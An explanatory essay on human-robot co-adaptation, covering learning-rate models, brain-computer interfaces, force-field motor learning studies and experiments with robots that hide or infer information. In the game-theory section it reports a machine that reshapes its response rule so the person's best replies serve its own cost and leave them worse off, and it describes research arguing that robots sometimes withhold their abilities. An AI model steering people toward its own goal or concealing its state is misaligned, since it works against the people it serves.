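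Parts are landing 10 mm too far right, and a worker corrects a fifth of each miss. Beside a robot with a learning rate of 0.05, the worker eventually learns to aim 8 mm to the left. Beside a robot with a learning rate of 0.8, the worker aims 2 mm to the left after the first placement, and the miss disappears because the robot supplies the other 8 mm. The worker could naturally but wrongly conclude that a small change of aim has a large effect. If the robot returns to its default settings overnight, the first part the next morning lands 8 mm off.

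Fast learning has another cost if placements also vary at random, because both partners then "correct" misses that would not have recurred. With random scatter of 1 mm (one standard deviation) and the same worker, the model gives these results:

| Robot's rate β | Initial miss left after one correction | Worker's final share | Lasting scatter of the misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% | 1.05 mm |
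| 0.05 | 75% | 80% | 1.07 mm |
| 0.2 | 60% | 50% | 1.12 mm |
| 0.8 | none | 20% | 1.41 mm |
| 1.6 | 80%, on the other side | 11% | 3.16 mm |

When the robot learns at the rate that removes the original miss fastest, the worker learns little of the skill and the robot keeps shifting in response to random errors. At lower rates, the robot nearly stops changing once the systematic miss is gone. An adaptive robot therefore keeps changing what its partner has learned if it learns fast from noisy errors or works towards a different target from its partner's, but not every robot that learns does this.

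### The two-learners problem in brain-computer interfaces

Much of the published mathematics on this subject comes from research on brain-computer interfaces, in which an algorithm called a decoder turns brain activity into commands for a cursor or other device. The user learns to produce signals the decoder can read while the decoder learns to read that user's signals.

In *A mathematical model for the two-learners problem*, Müller, Vidaurre and colleagues (2017) presented what they describe as the first generic theoretical formulation of co-adaptive learning. In their example, a human and a machine are linear learners coupled by a joint loss function, so both try to reduce the same measure of error. Unlike the pair placing parts, each learner also estimates the other's parameters. In simulation, the pair easily stalled or got out of sync at some settings, but it converged quickly across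 a broad range where the machine's learning rate was moderate, largely regardless of the human's. In an experiment with people controlling a distorted cursor, moderate rates also gave the best performance and behavioural ratings.

The placement model suggests why one robot rate can suit many people. For workers who correct between 10% and 40% of each miss, a robot rate of 0.7 leaves no more than 20% of the miss after each correction. At 0.05, up to 85% would remain, and at 1.8, some pairs would converge slowly and others would diverge. But Müller and colleagues' result is about how well and how quickly the pair learns. A worker who corrects 10% of each miss beside a robot with a rate of 0.7 makes only an eighth of the total correction, so the worker may learn very little about the tool even when the rate suits the team.

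Game theory allows the two sides to have different goals. In *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri (2024) treats the user and decoder as players who each adjust in small steps to reduce their own loss function, a method called gradient descent. She looks for stationary points, where neither player would gain by making a small change alone, and asks whether the learning reaches them. She identifies three settings that a designer controls: the decoder's learning rate, its starting point, and how heavily it weighs its own "effort" against the task error.

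The effort term repairs a weakness of the placement model, in which any split of the 10 mm is a resting point. Suppose that each partner minimises

½ × miss² + ½ × λ × (own correction)²

where λ is the price of effort. At rest, the miss equals λ times the correction for each partner. If λ is 0.1 for both, each supplies 4.8 mm and a miss of 0.5 mm remains. If the designer raises the robot's λ to 0.4, the worker's part rises to 7.4 mm, the robot's falls to 1.9, and the remaining miss is still only 0.7 mm. The designer can thus decide how much the person learns at a small cost in accuracy. The penalty also ends the tug-of-war over a 1 mm disagreement, although not gracefully: the worker comes to rest supplying 9.5 mm, with the robot pushing half a millimetre the wrong way.

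Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues tested predictions of this kind on 14 people who steered a cursor with their forearm muscles (*Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*). According to Orange's *Co-adaptation when the algorithm learns too fast for humans*, performance fell when the decoder learned fast, and people changed their muscular strategy less. This result fits what Klein and colleagues expected of confused operators, but it doesn't confirm their explanation, because the formula α/(α + β) also predicts that people will change less when the machine learns faster, even if they are as willing to learn as before.

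De Santis (2021), in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, observes that these models assume that the user's intention is known and that the task's goal is defined and accessible. Neither assumption holds for a cobot that has to infer which pins the worker is heading for. De Santis modelled an interface that lacks this knowledge. It turns eight signals from the user's arms into the two coordinates of a cursor, and it adapts by responding more to the combinations of signals the user produces most. The simulated user repeats actions in proportion to how much they move the cursor.

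She simulated 400 combinations of learning rates. Earlier theory had suggested that unequal rates were more likely to reach a stable equilibrium, but her simulations gave the best results when user and interface learned at comparable rates. The worst combinations included a fast interface with a very slow user and a very fast user with a slow interface. Her results conflict with the theory less than they seem to, because her interface does not correct a shared error and so cannot over-correct one. She also measured success mainly by how closely the user's actions matched the actions the interface responded to. An interface can achieve that match by doing all the adapting itself, in which case the user may have learned nothing that lasts until the next day.

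### When the disagreement is about a plan

A person can correct half of a 10 mm miss but has to choose one of two sets of pins. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) treat such choices as a two-player game with incomplete information. The robot chooses the policy with the highest expected reward, given its uncertainty about how the person will behave. In their model of human adaptation, the person remembers only recent steps, infers the robot's plan from them, and switches to that plan with a probability called adaptability.

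When both partners adapt, they can coordinate worse than when only one does. Suppose the worker is heading for the left-hand pins and the robot for the right-hand ones, and each independently switches to the other's plan with a probability of 0.9. After one round, they still disagree 82% of the time, mostly because they have swapped plans, like two people stepping aside for each other in a corridor. If only one of them can switch, they disagree 10% of the time.

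Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot avoids the swap by first making a move that tests whether the person will yield. It then updates its belief about their adaptability and either guides them to the plan it rates as better or follows theirs. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities that a worker is flexible, yielding 80% of the time, or stubborn, yielding 10% of the time. After two refusals, the probability that the worker is stubborn rises to about 95%, and the robot gives way. This is inference rather than online adaptation in the strict sense, so the worker has to cope with a hidden belief instead of a changing rule.

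### Slow, alternating, bounded and frozen robots

The models suggest several ways for a designer to restrain a learning robot, each with its own price.

If the robot learns much more slowly than the person, its behavior stays almost constant, so the person can learn it. The robot then adjusts to what the person has settled on. With the person's learning rate α at 0.2 and the robot's rate β at 0.02, the person supplies 91% of the correction. But if the person stops improving with part of the miss uncorrected, the robot needs about 34 placements to halve what is left. It will also respond late to anything that changes within the hour. Learning would also be stable if the person were the slower learner, but the robot would then do nearly all of it.

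If the two sides take turns learning, the miss after one turn each is (1 − α)(1 − β) times what it was. With both rates at 1.1, that is 1%, so the pair that diverged when learning simultaneously now converges. With both rates at 0.9, whoever goes first makes 91% of the correction. But people cannot stop learning on request, so in practice the robot has to keep its behavior fixed for a block of placements and then update once. After ten such placements, a worker who learns at 0.2 has cut the 10 mm miss to 1.1 mm, which leaves the robot little to change. The worker then faces that change all at once, but the designer can choose and announce the moment.

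Another option is to let both sides learn, but have the machine account for the person's learning. In *A Multi-Agent Control Framework for Co-Adaptation in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Merel and colleagues gave a decoder an update rule that does this, and it improved co-adaptation in simulation. But the decoder needs a sound model of how people learn.

Klein and colleagues recommend letting people set explicit limits on what an agent may do, since its behaviour becomes more predictable within them. If the plate-carrying robot could lower its damping from 1,100 to no less than 900, a 22-newton push would move the plate at no more than 2.4 cm per second, compared with the 2 cm per second that the worker had learned. The limit reduces the size of a surprise, but it does not make the partners settle. If both learn at a rate of 1.1 and the robot may shift its path by no more than 2 mm either way,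 the misses in the placement model stop growing but alternate indefinitely between about 4.4 mm to the right and 4.4 mm to the left. A limit also prevents the robot from adapting fully to anyone who needs a larger change.

**Freezing** the robot's learning during work, by setting β to zero, makes the person the only learner. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) make the strongest theoretical argument for this in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. They show that, under their assumptions, co-adaptation cannot outperform the best fixed decoder combined with optimal learning by the user. The intuition is that any decoder reached through co-adaptation could have been used from the start, and a user who learns optimally would then do at least as well with it. But the result concerns eventual performance, not how long people take to reach it. It also assumes that someone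 can choose the best decoder before the user starts, and that the user will find the best way to use it.

### The burden on the person

One objection to a robot that never adapts is that it leaves all the learning to the person. In the placement model, the worker's share becomes 100%, however slow the worker is. Sam Burden, an engineer on the game-theoretic work, says in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) that human-centred engineering means "making devices that adapt to you" instead of requiring users to adapt to the device.

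There are good reasons to let the interface adapt. Madduri notes that learning a new interface can take hours to days of practice, and that more than 40% of people given upper-limb prostheses abandon them, partly because they are hard to use. In De Santis's simulations, a user who learned a fixed interface finished much further from it than one whose interface also adapted. *The dynamics of motor learning through the formation of internal models* points out that users' control can improve with practice or decline with illness, and concludes that the interface has to change with them.

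These arguments come mostly from devices that have to be fitted to a particular body before they work. A cobot under plain admittance control works for almost anyone from the first push, so adaptation has less to add, and a mistaken prediction can do more harm when the machine is moving a steel plate instead of a cursor. The evidence is also mixed. NCCR Robotics' *Brain-computer interface based on mutual learning* (2020) describes a study in which two tetraplegic users trained for a brain-controlled race. Its results suggest that people perform better when they are allowed to adapt to the machine. Perdikis, in *Brain-Machine Interfaces*, adds that research on training these interfaces has focused heavily on the machine's learning, so the scarcity of evidence for human learning may partly reflect what researchers chose to study.

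The reply also overlooks that a robot frozen *during work* can still be adjusted at other times. Madduri's own example of a bad fixed design is the 1940s aircraft cockpit, which was built for an average pilot and fit no one well. The remedy was to make the cockpit adjustable to each pilot, but a seat set before take-off still stays fixed during the landing. A robot could likewise load a worker's settings at the start of a shift and keep them until the end. This would not help a worker whose needs change within the shift, such as one who can handle the default damping at eight in the morning but not at three in the afternoon, though a robot that changes its settings only during breaks could help.

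## How people learn a tool whose response changes

Keeping a robot's settings fixed for a whole shift helps its partner only if practice teaches the partner to anticipate the robot's response. A fixed response would matter much less if the worker just got better at correcting the plate once it had gone astray, which might happen instead. *Adaptive representation of dynamics during learning of a motor task* (Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi, 1994) describes a way to distinguish these two kinds of learning, using a robot handle that pushed people's hands off course as they reached for a target.

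### Errors that appear when the force goes away

Eight people held the handle of a light robot arm and made 10 cm reaches to targets on a screen. The arm's motors could add a force proportional to the hand's speed. Along one diagonal the force resisted the movement, as a thick fluid would, and along the other it pushed the hand onward, in effect adding or subtracting about 15 newton-seconds per metre of damping. By the published formula, the force reaches nearly 6 newtons at the fastest point of a half-second reach. It was zero while the hand was still, so nobody could tell before moving whether it was on. The invented arm with variable damping poses the same difficulty.

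When Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi first switched the force on, during randomly chosen reaches, the hand veered off and then hooked back towards the target. They then left it on for most of 1,000 reaches. The paths of all eight people steadily straightened, though no one had told them what path to take. The researchers also turned the force off without warning on 24 reaches in each set of 250. On these reaches, the hand's errors were roughly a mirror image of the first ones, and they grew with practice.

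These opposite errors, called after-effects, are the evidence for an internal model. Someone who had only stiffened their arm would have moved fairly straight with or without the force, and someone who corrected for the force only after feeling it would have had nothing to correct once it was gone. An opposite error means that the person was already pushing against the absent force, so they must have expected it. When Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi simulated an arm whose controller included a term for the expected force, removing the force produced the same reversed hooks.

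After-effects also appeared in a part of the workspace where people had never encountered the force, so the participants had learned more than which force went with which movement. Their learning carried over in terms of joints and muscles rather than directions in space. A worker who moves to the other side of a bench could therefore expect the wrong response from the robot, even though the robot has not changed.

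The participants noticed little of this. Some reported intense effort during the first 250 reaches, but by the end many said they no longer felt the force. A worker may therefore have strong expectations about a robot without being able to describe them.

Researchers still dispute what people learn. In *What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?*, Moullet, Roby-Brami and Guigon (2022) found the mirror-image pattern absent or much weaker than computational models predict. They suggest that people learn to aim at shifted targets instead of learning new commands for the same target. The distinction matters for theories of the brain but less for a cobot's designer, because a worker who has learned to aim to one side will also miss when the robot's response changes.

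People can also learn the timing of a force. Levy, Pressman and colleagues (2010), in *Adaptation to Delayed Force Perturbations in Reaching Movements*, gave one group a force that lagged the hand's speed by 50 milliseconds. When the force was unexpectedly absent, this group's errors came later in the reach than those of a group that had practised without the delay. People can apparently learn a robot's response even when it comes a little late, provided that the delay is constant.

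### How much people learn from one surprise

The model of two partners placing parts assumed that the worker corrects a constant fraction α of each miss. Gonzalez Castro, Hadjiosif and colleagues (2014), in *Environmental Consistency Determines the Rate of Motor Adaptation*, measured such a fraction and found that it depends heavily on how the disturbance behaves. They used a slightly fuller rule:

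next expectation = A × present expectation + B × error

A is the share of the expectation that carries over to the next reach, and B is the learning rate, which corresponds to α. To measure B, they had the robot hold the hand on a straight path for one reach, so any sideways push by the person showed what force they expected. The robot applied the disturbing force on the next reach, then held the path straight again on the third. The learning rate was the change in sideways push between the two straight-path reaches, divided by the push that would have cancelled the force. It was about 0.09 on the first exposure.

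Different groups then practised with different sequences of force. Gonzalez Castro and colleagues defined a sequence's consistency as the correlation between the forces on consecutive reaches.

| Sequence of forces | Consistency | People | Learning rate in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| One push, then an opposite one, then a pause | −0.30 | 21 | 0.015 |
| Isolated pushes | −0.05 | 12 | 0.058 |
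| Random from reach to reach | 0.02 | 13 | 0.044 |
| Slow random drift | 0.76 | 23 | 0.097 |
| Same push 7 times, then a pause | 0.74 | 12 | 0.191 |
| Same push 20 times, then a pause | 0.90 | 28 | 0.303 |

Learning rates differ by a factor of 20 between the first row and the last. The amount of variation doesn't explain this, because the random sequence varied about as much as the blocks of 20. The amount of practice doesn't explain it either, because one group had 540 isolated pushes, as many as the people who had pushes in blocks of 20, and finished with a learning rate of only 0.03.

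The drift condition is the closest of these to a robot that adapts slowly, and its results are evidence against the strongest version of the worry about adaptation. Although the force was never quite the same twice, people learned from each error about as readily as they had at the start, and more than twice as readily as from random forces. They learned faster still when the same force kept coming back, so a robot that drifts is slower to learn than one that returns to a few familiar settings.

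If a goal-inferring robot misjudges one placement in twenty at random, its mistakes are more like the isolated pushes. The worker would learn little from each one, which is sensible because the mistake is little help in predicting the next placement. An occasional wrong inference should therefore not undo much of what the worker has learned. But if the robot's estimate changes from one movement to the next and the worker has no clue to the robot's state, the worker may learn almost nothing. For this kind of learning, an estimate that changes rapidly under a fixed rule could be worse than a rule that changes slowly, the opposite of the ranking in the original claim.

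When the forces varied a lot, participants compensated for the lack of prediction by correcting more strongly during the reach. In the random sequence, they eventually cut the sideways error within a disturbed reach by 42% compared with their first disturbed reach, against about 22% for the blocks of 7 and 20. A worker beside an erratic robot may therefore still finish the job by reacting. However, the correction can only begin after the error has, which is acceptable when moving a handle but may be too late to prevent injury to a finger under a steel plate.

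Gonzalez Castro and colleagues also gave people a single push in the opposite direction after many blocks of the same push. On the next reach, people adjusted in the wrong direction, as though the familiar push had returned. A worker used to a robot that speeds up every afternoon could respond in the same way the first time it slows down.

Even when the force was consistent, people had cancelled only 50 to 70% of it by the end of the blocks of 7 or 20 reaches. Someone who learned 30% of each error and forgot nothing would have cancelled 92% after seven reaches. If they lost 13% of their expectation between reaches, they would level off at 70%.

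### A memory for errors

In *A Memory of Errors in Sensorimotor Learning* (2014), Herzfeld, Vaswani and colleagues reached a similar result and proposed a mechanism. Three groups of nine people made reaches while a force pushed on them. The force switched direction slowly for one group, at a medium rate for another and rapidly for the third, and it averaged zero in every block of 30 reaches. The researchers then tested all three groups with the same probe force, which produced errors of the same size. The slow-switching group came to learn more from those errors, and the rapid-switching group came to learn less.

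In one model, people adjust how much they learn from an error according to the error that follows. If the next error is in the same direction, the first correction was evidently too small, and people become more sensitive to errors of that size and direction. If the next error is in the opposite direction, they become less sensitive. A test on 16 people confirmed the model's unusual prediction that both changes could happen at once. Participants had to produce a steady force of 16 newtons against disturbances, which first alternated rapidly at 8 newtons and then changed slowly at 4 newtons. Afterwards, they had become less sensitive to an 8-newton error in one direction and more sensitive to a 4-newton error in the other.

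The same mechanism could steady a worker and a robot that together over-correct. According to the model, errors that alternate in direction should make the worker learn less from each one, which would damp the oscillation. The worker would then leave more of the correction to the robot. Herzfeld and colleagues did not test this, because their disturbances didn't respond to what people learned.

Runaway over-correction also looks less likely at measured rates than it did in the invented examples. If a person corrects at most 0.3 of each miss, the placement model diverges only when the robot's rate exceeds 1.7, or 0.7 if each correction is based on an outdated miss. These thresholds don't apply to a person who deliberately aims somewhere else, because they could correct a whole miss at once.

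The worker's share of the learning looks more vulnerable. In the placement model, with a robot that learns at a rate of 0.05, a worker who learns at 0.303 supplies 86% of the final correction, one who learns at 0.089 supplies 64%, and one who learns at 0.015 supplies 23%. These figures are rough because they apply learning rates for resisting a force to a task of placing parts. But they suggest that an erratic robot could do most of the adapting because its partner has reasonably stopped learning from it.

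Herzfeld and colleagues also tested how quickly people relearn, using groups of ten who moved a cursor whose motion the computer rotated by 30 degrees. People who first met the rotation suddenly and then practised without it learned it faster the second time, but people who first met it gradually didn't. In the model, this is because a gradual change never produces the large errors that people later recognise.

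A robot that adapts slowly might therefore spare the worker some bad placements but leave them no better prepared when it returns to its defaults and starts again. If a few bad placements are safe, the worker may learn more from an abrupt change made at an announced time. In one group, a break of a minute or two before the rotation disappeared made the resulting errors smaller, which mildly supports having a robot change its settings only during breaks.

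### Playing against a machine that adapts

None of these force sequences depended on what the participant did. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) studied machines that adapt to the person. Their three experiments each had 20 participants, recruited online. Chasnov and colleagues published the experiments in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025.

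The participants moved a cursor left or right to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The height of the bar depended on the cursor's position h and on a number m that the machine chose and did not show. The machine had a cost of its own to minimise:

½m² + h² − hm

For any given h, this is lowest when m equals h. In the first experiment, the machine therefore moved m a fraction β of the way towards h at each update. Chasnov and colleagues tried seven values of β between 0 and 1 in random order, with two 40-second trials of each.

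When β was 0, m stayed at −0.2, and the person's best reply was to put the cursor there. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its own action alone. When β was 1, m copied the cursor at every update. A person who took the copying into account would do best at +0.2, a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side leads, knowing how the other will respond. As the machine learned faster, participants' typical positions shifted from the Nash equilibrium to the Stackelberg equilibrium. By the published formula, the person's cost falls from 0.144 to 0.080, so in this game the person did better with a faster machine.

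Chasnov and colleagues note that people who only followed the slope of their own cost would have ended up at the same point whatever the machine's adaptation rate. The participants must have learned something about how the machine responded, even though they could see only the bar. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) also reports that this rate changes where the pair ends up.

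This seems to contradict the study by Madduri and colleagues, in which people did worse with a fast-learning decoder. A likely reason is that the decoder revised the relation between muscle activity and cursor movement, while the machine in the game always kept the same update rule. At the fastest setting, the machine finished responding before anyone could notice a delay, so it behaved like a tool with the fixed response "m equals h", which is easy to learn. A slower machine may be harder to exploit. If it updates 60 times a second with β at 0.003, it takes about four seconds to close half the gap to the cursor, so someone who judges each move by its immediate effect could easily miss the response.

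In the second and third experiments, the machine changed its response rule between trials. In the second, it shifted m slightly, measured how people reacted, and chose its best rule given that reaction. In the third, it tried two slightly different rules and moved towards whichever lowered its own cost. The table gives the outcomes that theory predicts, with costs calculated from the published formulas.

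| Machine's method | Predicted outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed action | Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Fast copying | Stackelberg equilibrium, person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Modelling the person's reaction | Each side's expectation of the other is correct | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Adjusting its rule to cut its own cost | Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

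The second and third experiments both began near the second row. In the second experiment, the response rules moved significantly towards the predicted outcome, but the change in people's cursor positions was not statistically significant. In the third, the machine's final costs did not differ significantly from the lowest it could achieve. Participants still made the best reply to each rule they faced, but the machine had arranged the rules so that those replies served its own goal and left the participants worse off.

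A person and a machine can therefore converge, with the person responding as well as possible, even if the person doesn't know what the machine is doing. This weakens any argument that infers a cobot is predictable from the fact that the team's performance has levelled off. It also makes the choice of the robot's goal more important. Chasnov and colleagues suggest choosing a cost function for the machine that reflects the person's interests, such as how much energy they use. The plate-carrying controller already partly does this by penalising the worker's predicted force.

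### Learning to read muscles

Interfaces that read muscle signals resemble cobots more closely, because people's commands are noisy and vary from person to person. *Simultaneous Three-Degrees-of-Freedom Prosthetic Control Based on Linear Regression and Closed-Loop* compares two ways to train a prosthesis controller. In open-loop training, users tense their muscles in set patterns without seeing the controller's output, and an algorithm fits the controller to the recordings. In closed-loop training, users see the output while the controller is learning, so the user and the controller can respond to each other.

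A practical drawback of the closed-loop method is that its result is specific to one person and one session. An engineer can retrain a controller later from open-loop recordings alone, but closed-loop training requires the user to be present. In a factory, each worker would need to take part in training the robot.

*Context-informed incremental learning improves both the performance and resilience of myoelectric control* used a game to supply information that such a system usually lacks, which is where the user is trying to go. Players steered a crosshair onto a planet and held it there for three seconds. The system could infer the player's goal from the game and correct its reading of the muscle signals during play. The players then tried the interface in a separate target task. This kind of test measures how well people can steer the adapted interface, but it does not show whether they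 could have predicted its response beforehand, since a person can also steer well by making quick corrections.

### From a light handle to a steel plate

All of these people made simple movements, either moving a light handle or a cursor or pushing steadily. None were fitting a part or had a second hand near a fixture. The sessions were also short. Participants in the online game played for 10 to 14 minutes, and Gonzalez Castro and colleagues shortened some of the pauses to keep their experiments under four hours. A cobot operator has months, which might be enough to recognise several robot states from small clues and learn a response to each. But the operator may also be watching the part and thinking about the next step, which could slow learning.

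These studies also never combined real forces with a machine that responded to the person. The disturbance in the force-field experiments didn't respond to the person's learning, while the online game had a responsive machine but no forces to feel. Reviews of co-adaptation don't necessarily fill this gap. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) covers 77 reports but excludes studies focused on motor adaptation.

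The older experiments offer a way to measure what a worker expects. A cobot with a force sensor could occasionally hold the plate on a straight, slow path and record how hard the worker pushes sideways, much as the robot handle did. This would be safer than changing the response without warning to see which way the worker errs. It may also reveal more than a questionnaire, because many of the 1994 participants stopped feeling a force they were still pushing against.

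## Experiments with robots that hide or infer information

The force-field experiments measured what people expected a robot handle to do, but the handle was not helping them with a task. In experiments on collaboration, the robot usually acts on something the person cannot see, such as an ability, a plan or an estimate of the person's goal, but researchers mostly measure how well the team performed and how much people liked the robot. Neither measure shows whether people could predict what the robot would do next.

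The robots in this section all follow a fixed rule, so adaptation cannot explain any confusion they cause.

### A robot that hides what it can do

In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey argue that a robot should sometimes withhold information from its human partner, even when both want the same thing. They model the collaboration as a game in which both always receive the same reward, but the robot has a "type" that the person cannot observe. In their main example, a capable robot can reach any block on a table, while a confused robot can reach only the small blocks nearby. The person starts with a probability for each type and updates these probabilities after each robot action. The person and the robot act at the same time, and the game ends after a set number of steps.

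Sagheb and colleagues find the best behaviour by working out the value of every situation. If s is the state of the task and b is the person's belief about the robot's type, the rule is

value of (s, b) = reward at s + the highest achievable sum, over the types, of b(type) × value of the next (s, b) with that type

The calculation produces one action for the person, who must act without knowing the robot's type, and a separate action for each type. Each robot action changes both b and s, so the calculation trades off what the person learns from a movement against its effect on the task.

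In this model, a robot is opaque if the person ends up with the same belief regardless of the robot's type. It is *fully* opaque if this happens whatever the person does, and *rationally* opaque if it happens when the person acts optimally but may not happen otherwise.

In the simplest example, the team moves along a line from 0 to 2. A near block at 0 is worth 1 point and a far block at 2 is worth 2 points. At each of the game's five steps, the person moves the team by 0.2 in either direction or leaves it in place. The robot adds a movement of 0.1, which can be in either direction if the robot is capable but only to the left if it is confused. The team starts at 0.6, and the person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable.

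If the person knew the robot was capable, both should move right, and they would reach the far block on the fifth step. With a confused robot, the team could get no further than 1.1. Heading right without knowing the robot's type has an expected reward of 0.4 (a 0.2 chance of earning 2), while heading left guarantees 1. According to Sagheb and colleagues, both types of robot should move left at every step whatever the person does, so the person never learns which type it was. If the team starts at 1.0 instead, the robot is only rationally opaque. It still heads left with an optimal partner, but if the partner pushes right, a capable robot turns round and heads for the far block.

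This result seems to depend on the person learning slowly. Suppose the person tests the robot by pushing right once from 0.6. If a capable robot also moves right, the team reaches 0.9 and can still get to the far block in the remaining four steps. If the robot moves left, the team is at 0.7 and can still get back to the near block. The test therefore raises the expected reward to 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. This works only if the person treats one rightward movement as proof that the robot is capable, which it logically is, since a confused robot cannot move right. But the person in the example is more cautious. When the team starts at 1.0 and the capable robot turns right, the person's final belief that it is capable is only 40%.

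Sagheb and colleagues solved the game in simulation for many starting positions and beliefs and counted how often opaque behaviour was optimal. It was optimal more often when the interaction was short and when the simulated person learned slowly or forgot what they had seen after each step. In interactions of only a few steps, it was sometimes optimal even with an ideal learner who could identify the robot's type from one revealing action. They found the same pattern with a simulated robot arm and three possible goals. They argue that revealing a type uses up actions that could have advanced the task, and that a person has little time to benefit from the information if the task is nearly over. A worker who will use the same cobot for months has plenty of time to benefit, so under this model the robot should reveal what it can do in most factory work.

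### What people did with the opaque robot

Sagheb and colleagues then tested the idea in two studies. In the online study, 30 participants shared control of a simulated car with a robot for three steps at a time, and the car's movement was the sum of the two inputs. In the other, 13 people built block towers with a real robot arm. The person added a block, then the robot put another on top. In both studies, the opaque robot planned only for the shared reward, while the transparent robot's planning also gave a bonus to actions that revealed its type.

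Teams earned significantly higher rewards with the opaque robot in both studies, although in the online study the difference was significant for passing and turning but not for parking. People rated the two robots about equally. After each tower, the researchers asked participants which type of robot they had worked with. Participants answered correctly 48% of the time with the opaque robot, which is no better than guessing, and 75% of the time with the transparent one.

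These results may reflect the opaque robot's consistent behaviour rather than a benefit of hiding its type. It chose the same block whether it was capable or confused, so its hidden type had no effect on its next action. By the earlier derivation, showing people the type would have removed no uncertainty about that action. The transparent robot chose different blocks depending on its type. Sagheb and colleagues suggest that the opaque robot's consistency may have helped people predict it, and that the transparent robot's changes of block may have made its next action harder to anticipate.

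The scoring makes this suggestion plausible. The team gained half a point when the person and the robot chose the same block and lost half a point when they chose different ones, whereas a taller block added only a tenth of a point. The robot always moved second so that people couldn't change their choice in response to it. A good score therefore depended largely on guessing the robot's next block, so the score indirectly measures predictability. But the researchers did not ask people to predict the next block, so the suggestion is still a hypothesis.

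If that is right, the experiment supports the worry about hidden states more than it undermines it, because people did worse with the robot whose hidden state affected its actions. It does not test the part of the claim about inference, because the robot's type was a fixed ability, not an estimate about the person. Participants also built only eight towers each, and they did not score significantly better in the last four than in the first four. A worker would have far longer to learn what a particular arm can reach.

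### Plans that give away their next steps

Fisac, Liu, Hamrick and colleagues did ask people to predict a robot's actions, in the experiments on t-predictability in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*. For a plan of T actions, t-predictability is the probability

P(aₜ₊₁, …, a_T | S, G, a₁, …, aₜ)

where S is the starting state, G is the goal that the person already knows, and a₁ to aₜ are the actions the person has seen. To calculate it, the researchers assumed that people expect efficient plans. They made the probability of a plan proportional to exp(−β × cost), where the cost was the distance travelled and β represents how strongly people expect efficiency. They set β to 1.

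Suppose a robot has to visit several stations, and its first stop leaves two possible orders for the rest, with costs of 10 and 10.5. By this formula, an observer gives the lower-cost order a probability of 62%. If a different first stop leaves orders with costs of 10 and 13, that probability is 95%. A robot that plans for 1-predictability would choose this other first stop even if it was slightly out of the way.

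In the online study, 200 people watched a robot visit zero, one or two targets and then clicked on the remaining targets in the order they expected. The robot used one of three planners. One took the shortest path, another planned for an observer who had seen one stop, and the third planned for an observer who had seen two. Across layouts and conditions, the model's predicted success rate correlated with people's actual success rate at 0.87. People generally predicted best when the planner's assumption matched the number of stops they had seen, but after two stops, the two-stop planner had no significant advantage over the one-stop planner.

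The planners for one and two stops made the robot harder to predict for people who had seen none of its actions. Even people who had seen two stops often found the two-stop planner's opening moves confusing or frustrating, although they predicted the rest of its route well. In a workplace, someone who looks up only at the start of a sequence sees these confusing moves without the later ones they were meant to explain.

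Fisac and colleagues also ran an in-person study with 14 people. A wheeled robot had to visit five targets, and each participant used a phone to steer a small rolling robot and disable a sensor at the third, fourth and fifth targets before the larger robot arrived. Participants succeeded more often when the larger robot planned for 1-predictability than when it took the shortest path, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with the 1-predictable robot. Participants working with that robot also disabled the sensors in the correct order more often, which is good evidence that they predicted its route better.

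Revealing information helped people working with the wheeled robot but lowered rewards in the block-stacking study. One likely reason is that the robots revealed different things. The wheeled robot's first stop made its next stops obvious, but people who worked out that an arm was "capable" still had to guess which block it would choose. For collaboration, information about a robot's next action is probably more useful than information about its internal state.

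However, the wheeled robot's route did not depend on its partner, so someone who had correctly inferred the rest of the plan could rely on it. A person cannot rely on an inferred plan in this way if the robot replans whenever its belief changes.

### Robots that act on the person's goal

Liu and colleagues tested inference more directly. On a web page, 196 participants each moved an avatar between five or six tasks while a robot avatar did the same. Either avatar could complete some tasks alone, but others needed both, and whichever arrived first had to wait.

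Each participant worked with three robots. A fixed robot made a joint plan at the start and kept to it unless the plan became unworkable. A reactive robot replanned each time the person reached a task. A predictive robot replanned while the person was still on the way. The predictive robot received the person's true goal for half the participants and had to infer it from the avatar's path for the other half. The researchers had curved the path to make the inference harder, and the robot inferred the wrong goal 27% of the time.

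Teams finished 0.52 seconds faster with the reactive robot than with the fixed one. Compared with the reactive robot, the predictive robot made teams 0.69 seconds faster when it had the true goal and 0.47 seconds faster when it had to infer it. The inferring robot therefore achieved about two thirds of the additional improvement despite frequent mistakes. People rated it 0.91 points higher than the reactive robot on seven-point scales for qualities such as fluency and trust.

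A robot can therefore act on a hidden estimate without harming performance or people's opinion of it, but Liu and colleagues did not measure predictability, because they never asked people where the robot would go next. They speculate that the replanned actions matched people's expectations, since people tend to expect a partner to behave rationally, but leave testing this to future work. They also report that the person and the fixed robot went for the same one-person task 18.1% of the time, compared with 8.6% for the inferring robot. People may have predicted the inferring robot better, but it could equally be that the robot got out of their way.

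Both robots in the comparison also had hidden states. The fixed robot followed a plan that participants never saw, which assigned tasks to them as well as to the robot. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer a robot that updates a hidden estimate from their choices to one that follows a hidden plan regardless of what they choose. Comparison with a robot that announced its plan, or that always did the leftmost task, would have been a better test of whether inference makes a robot less predictable to people.

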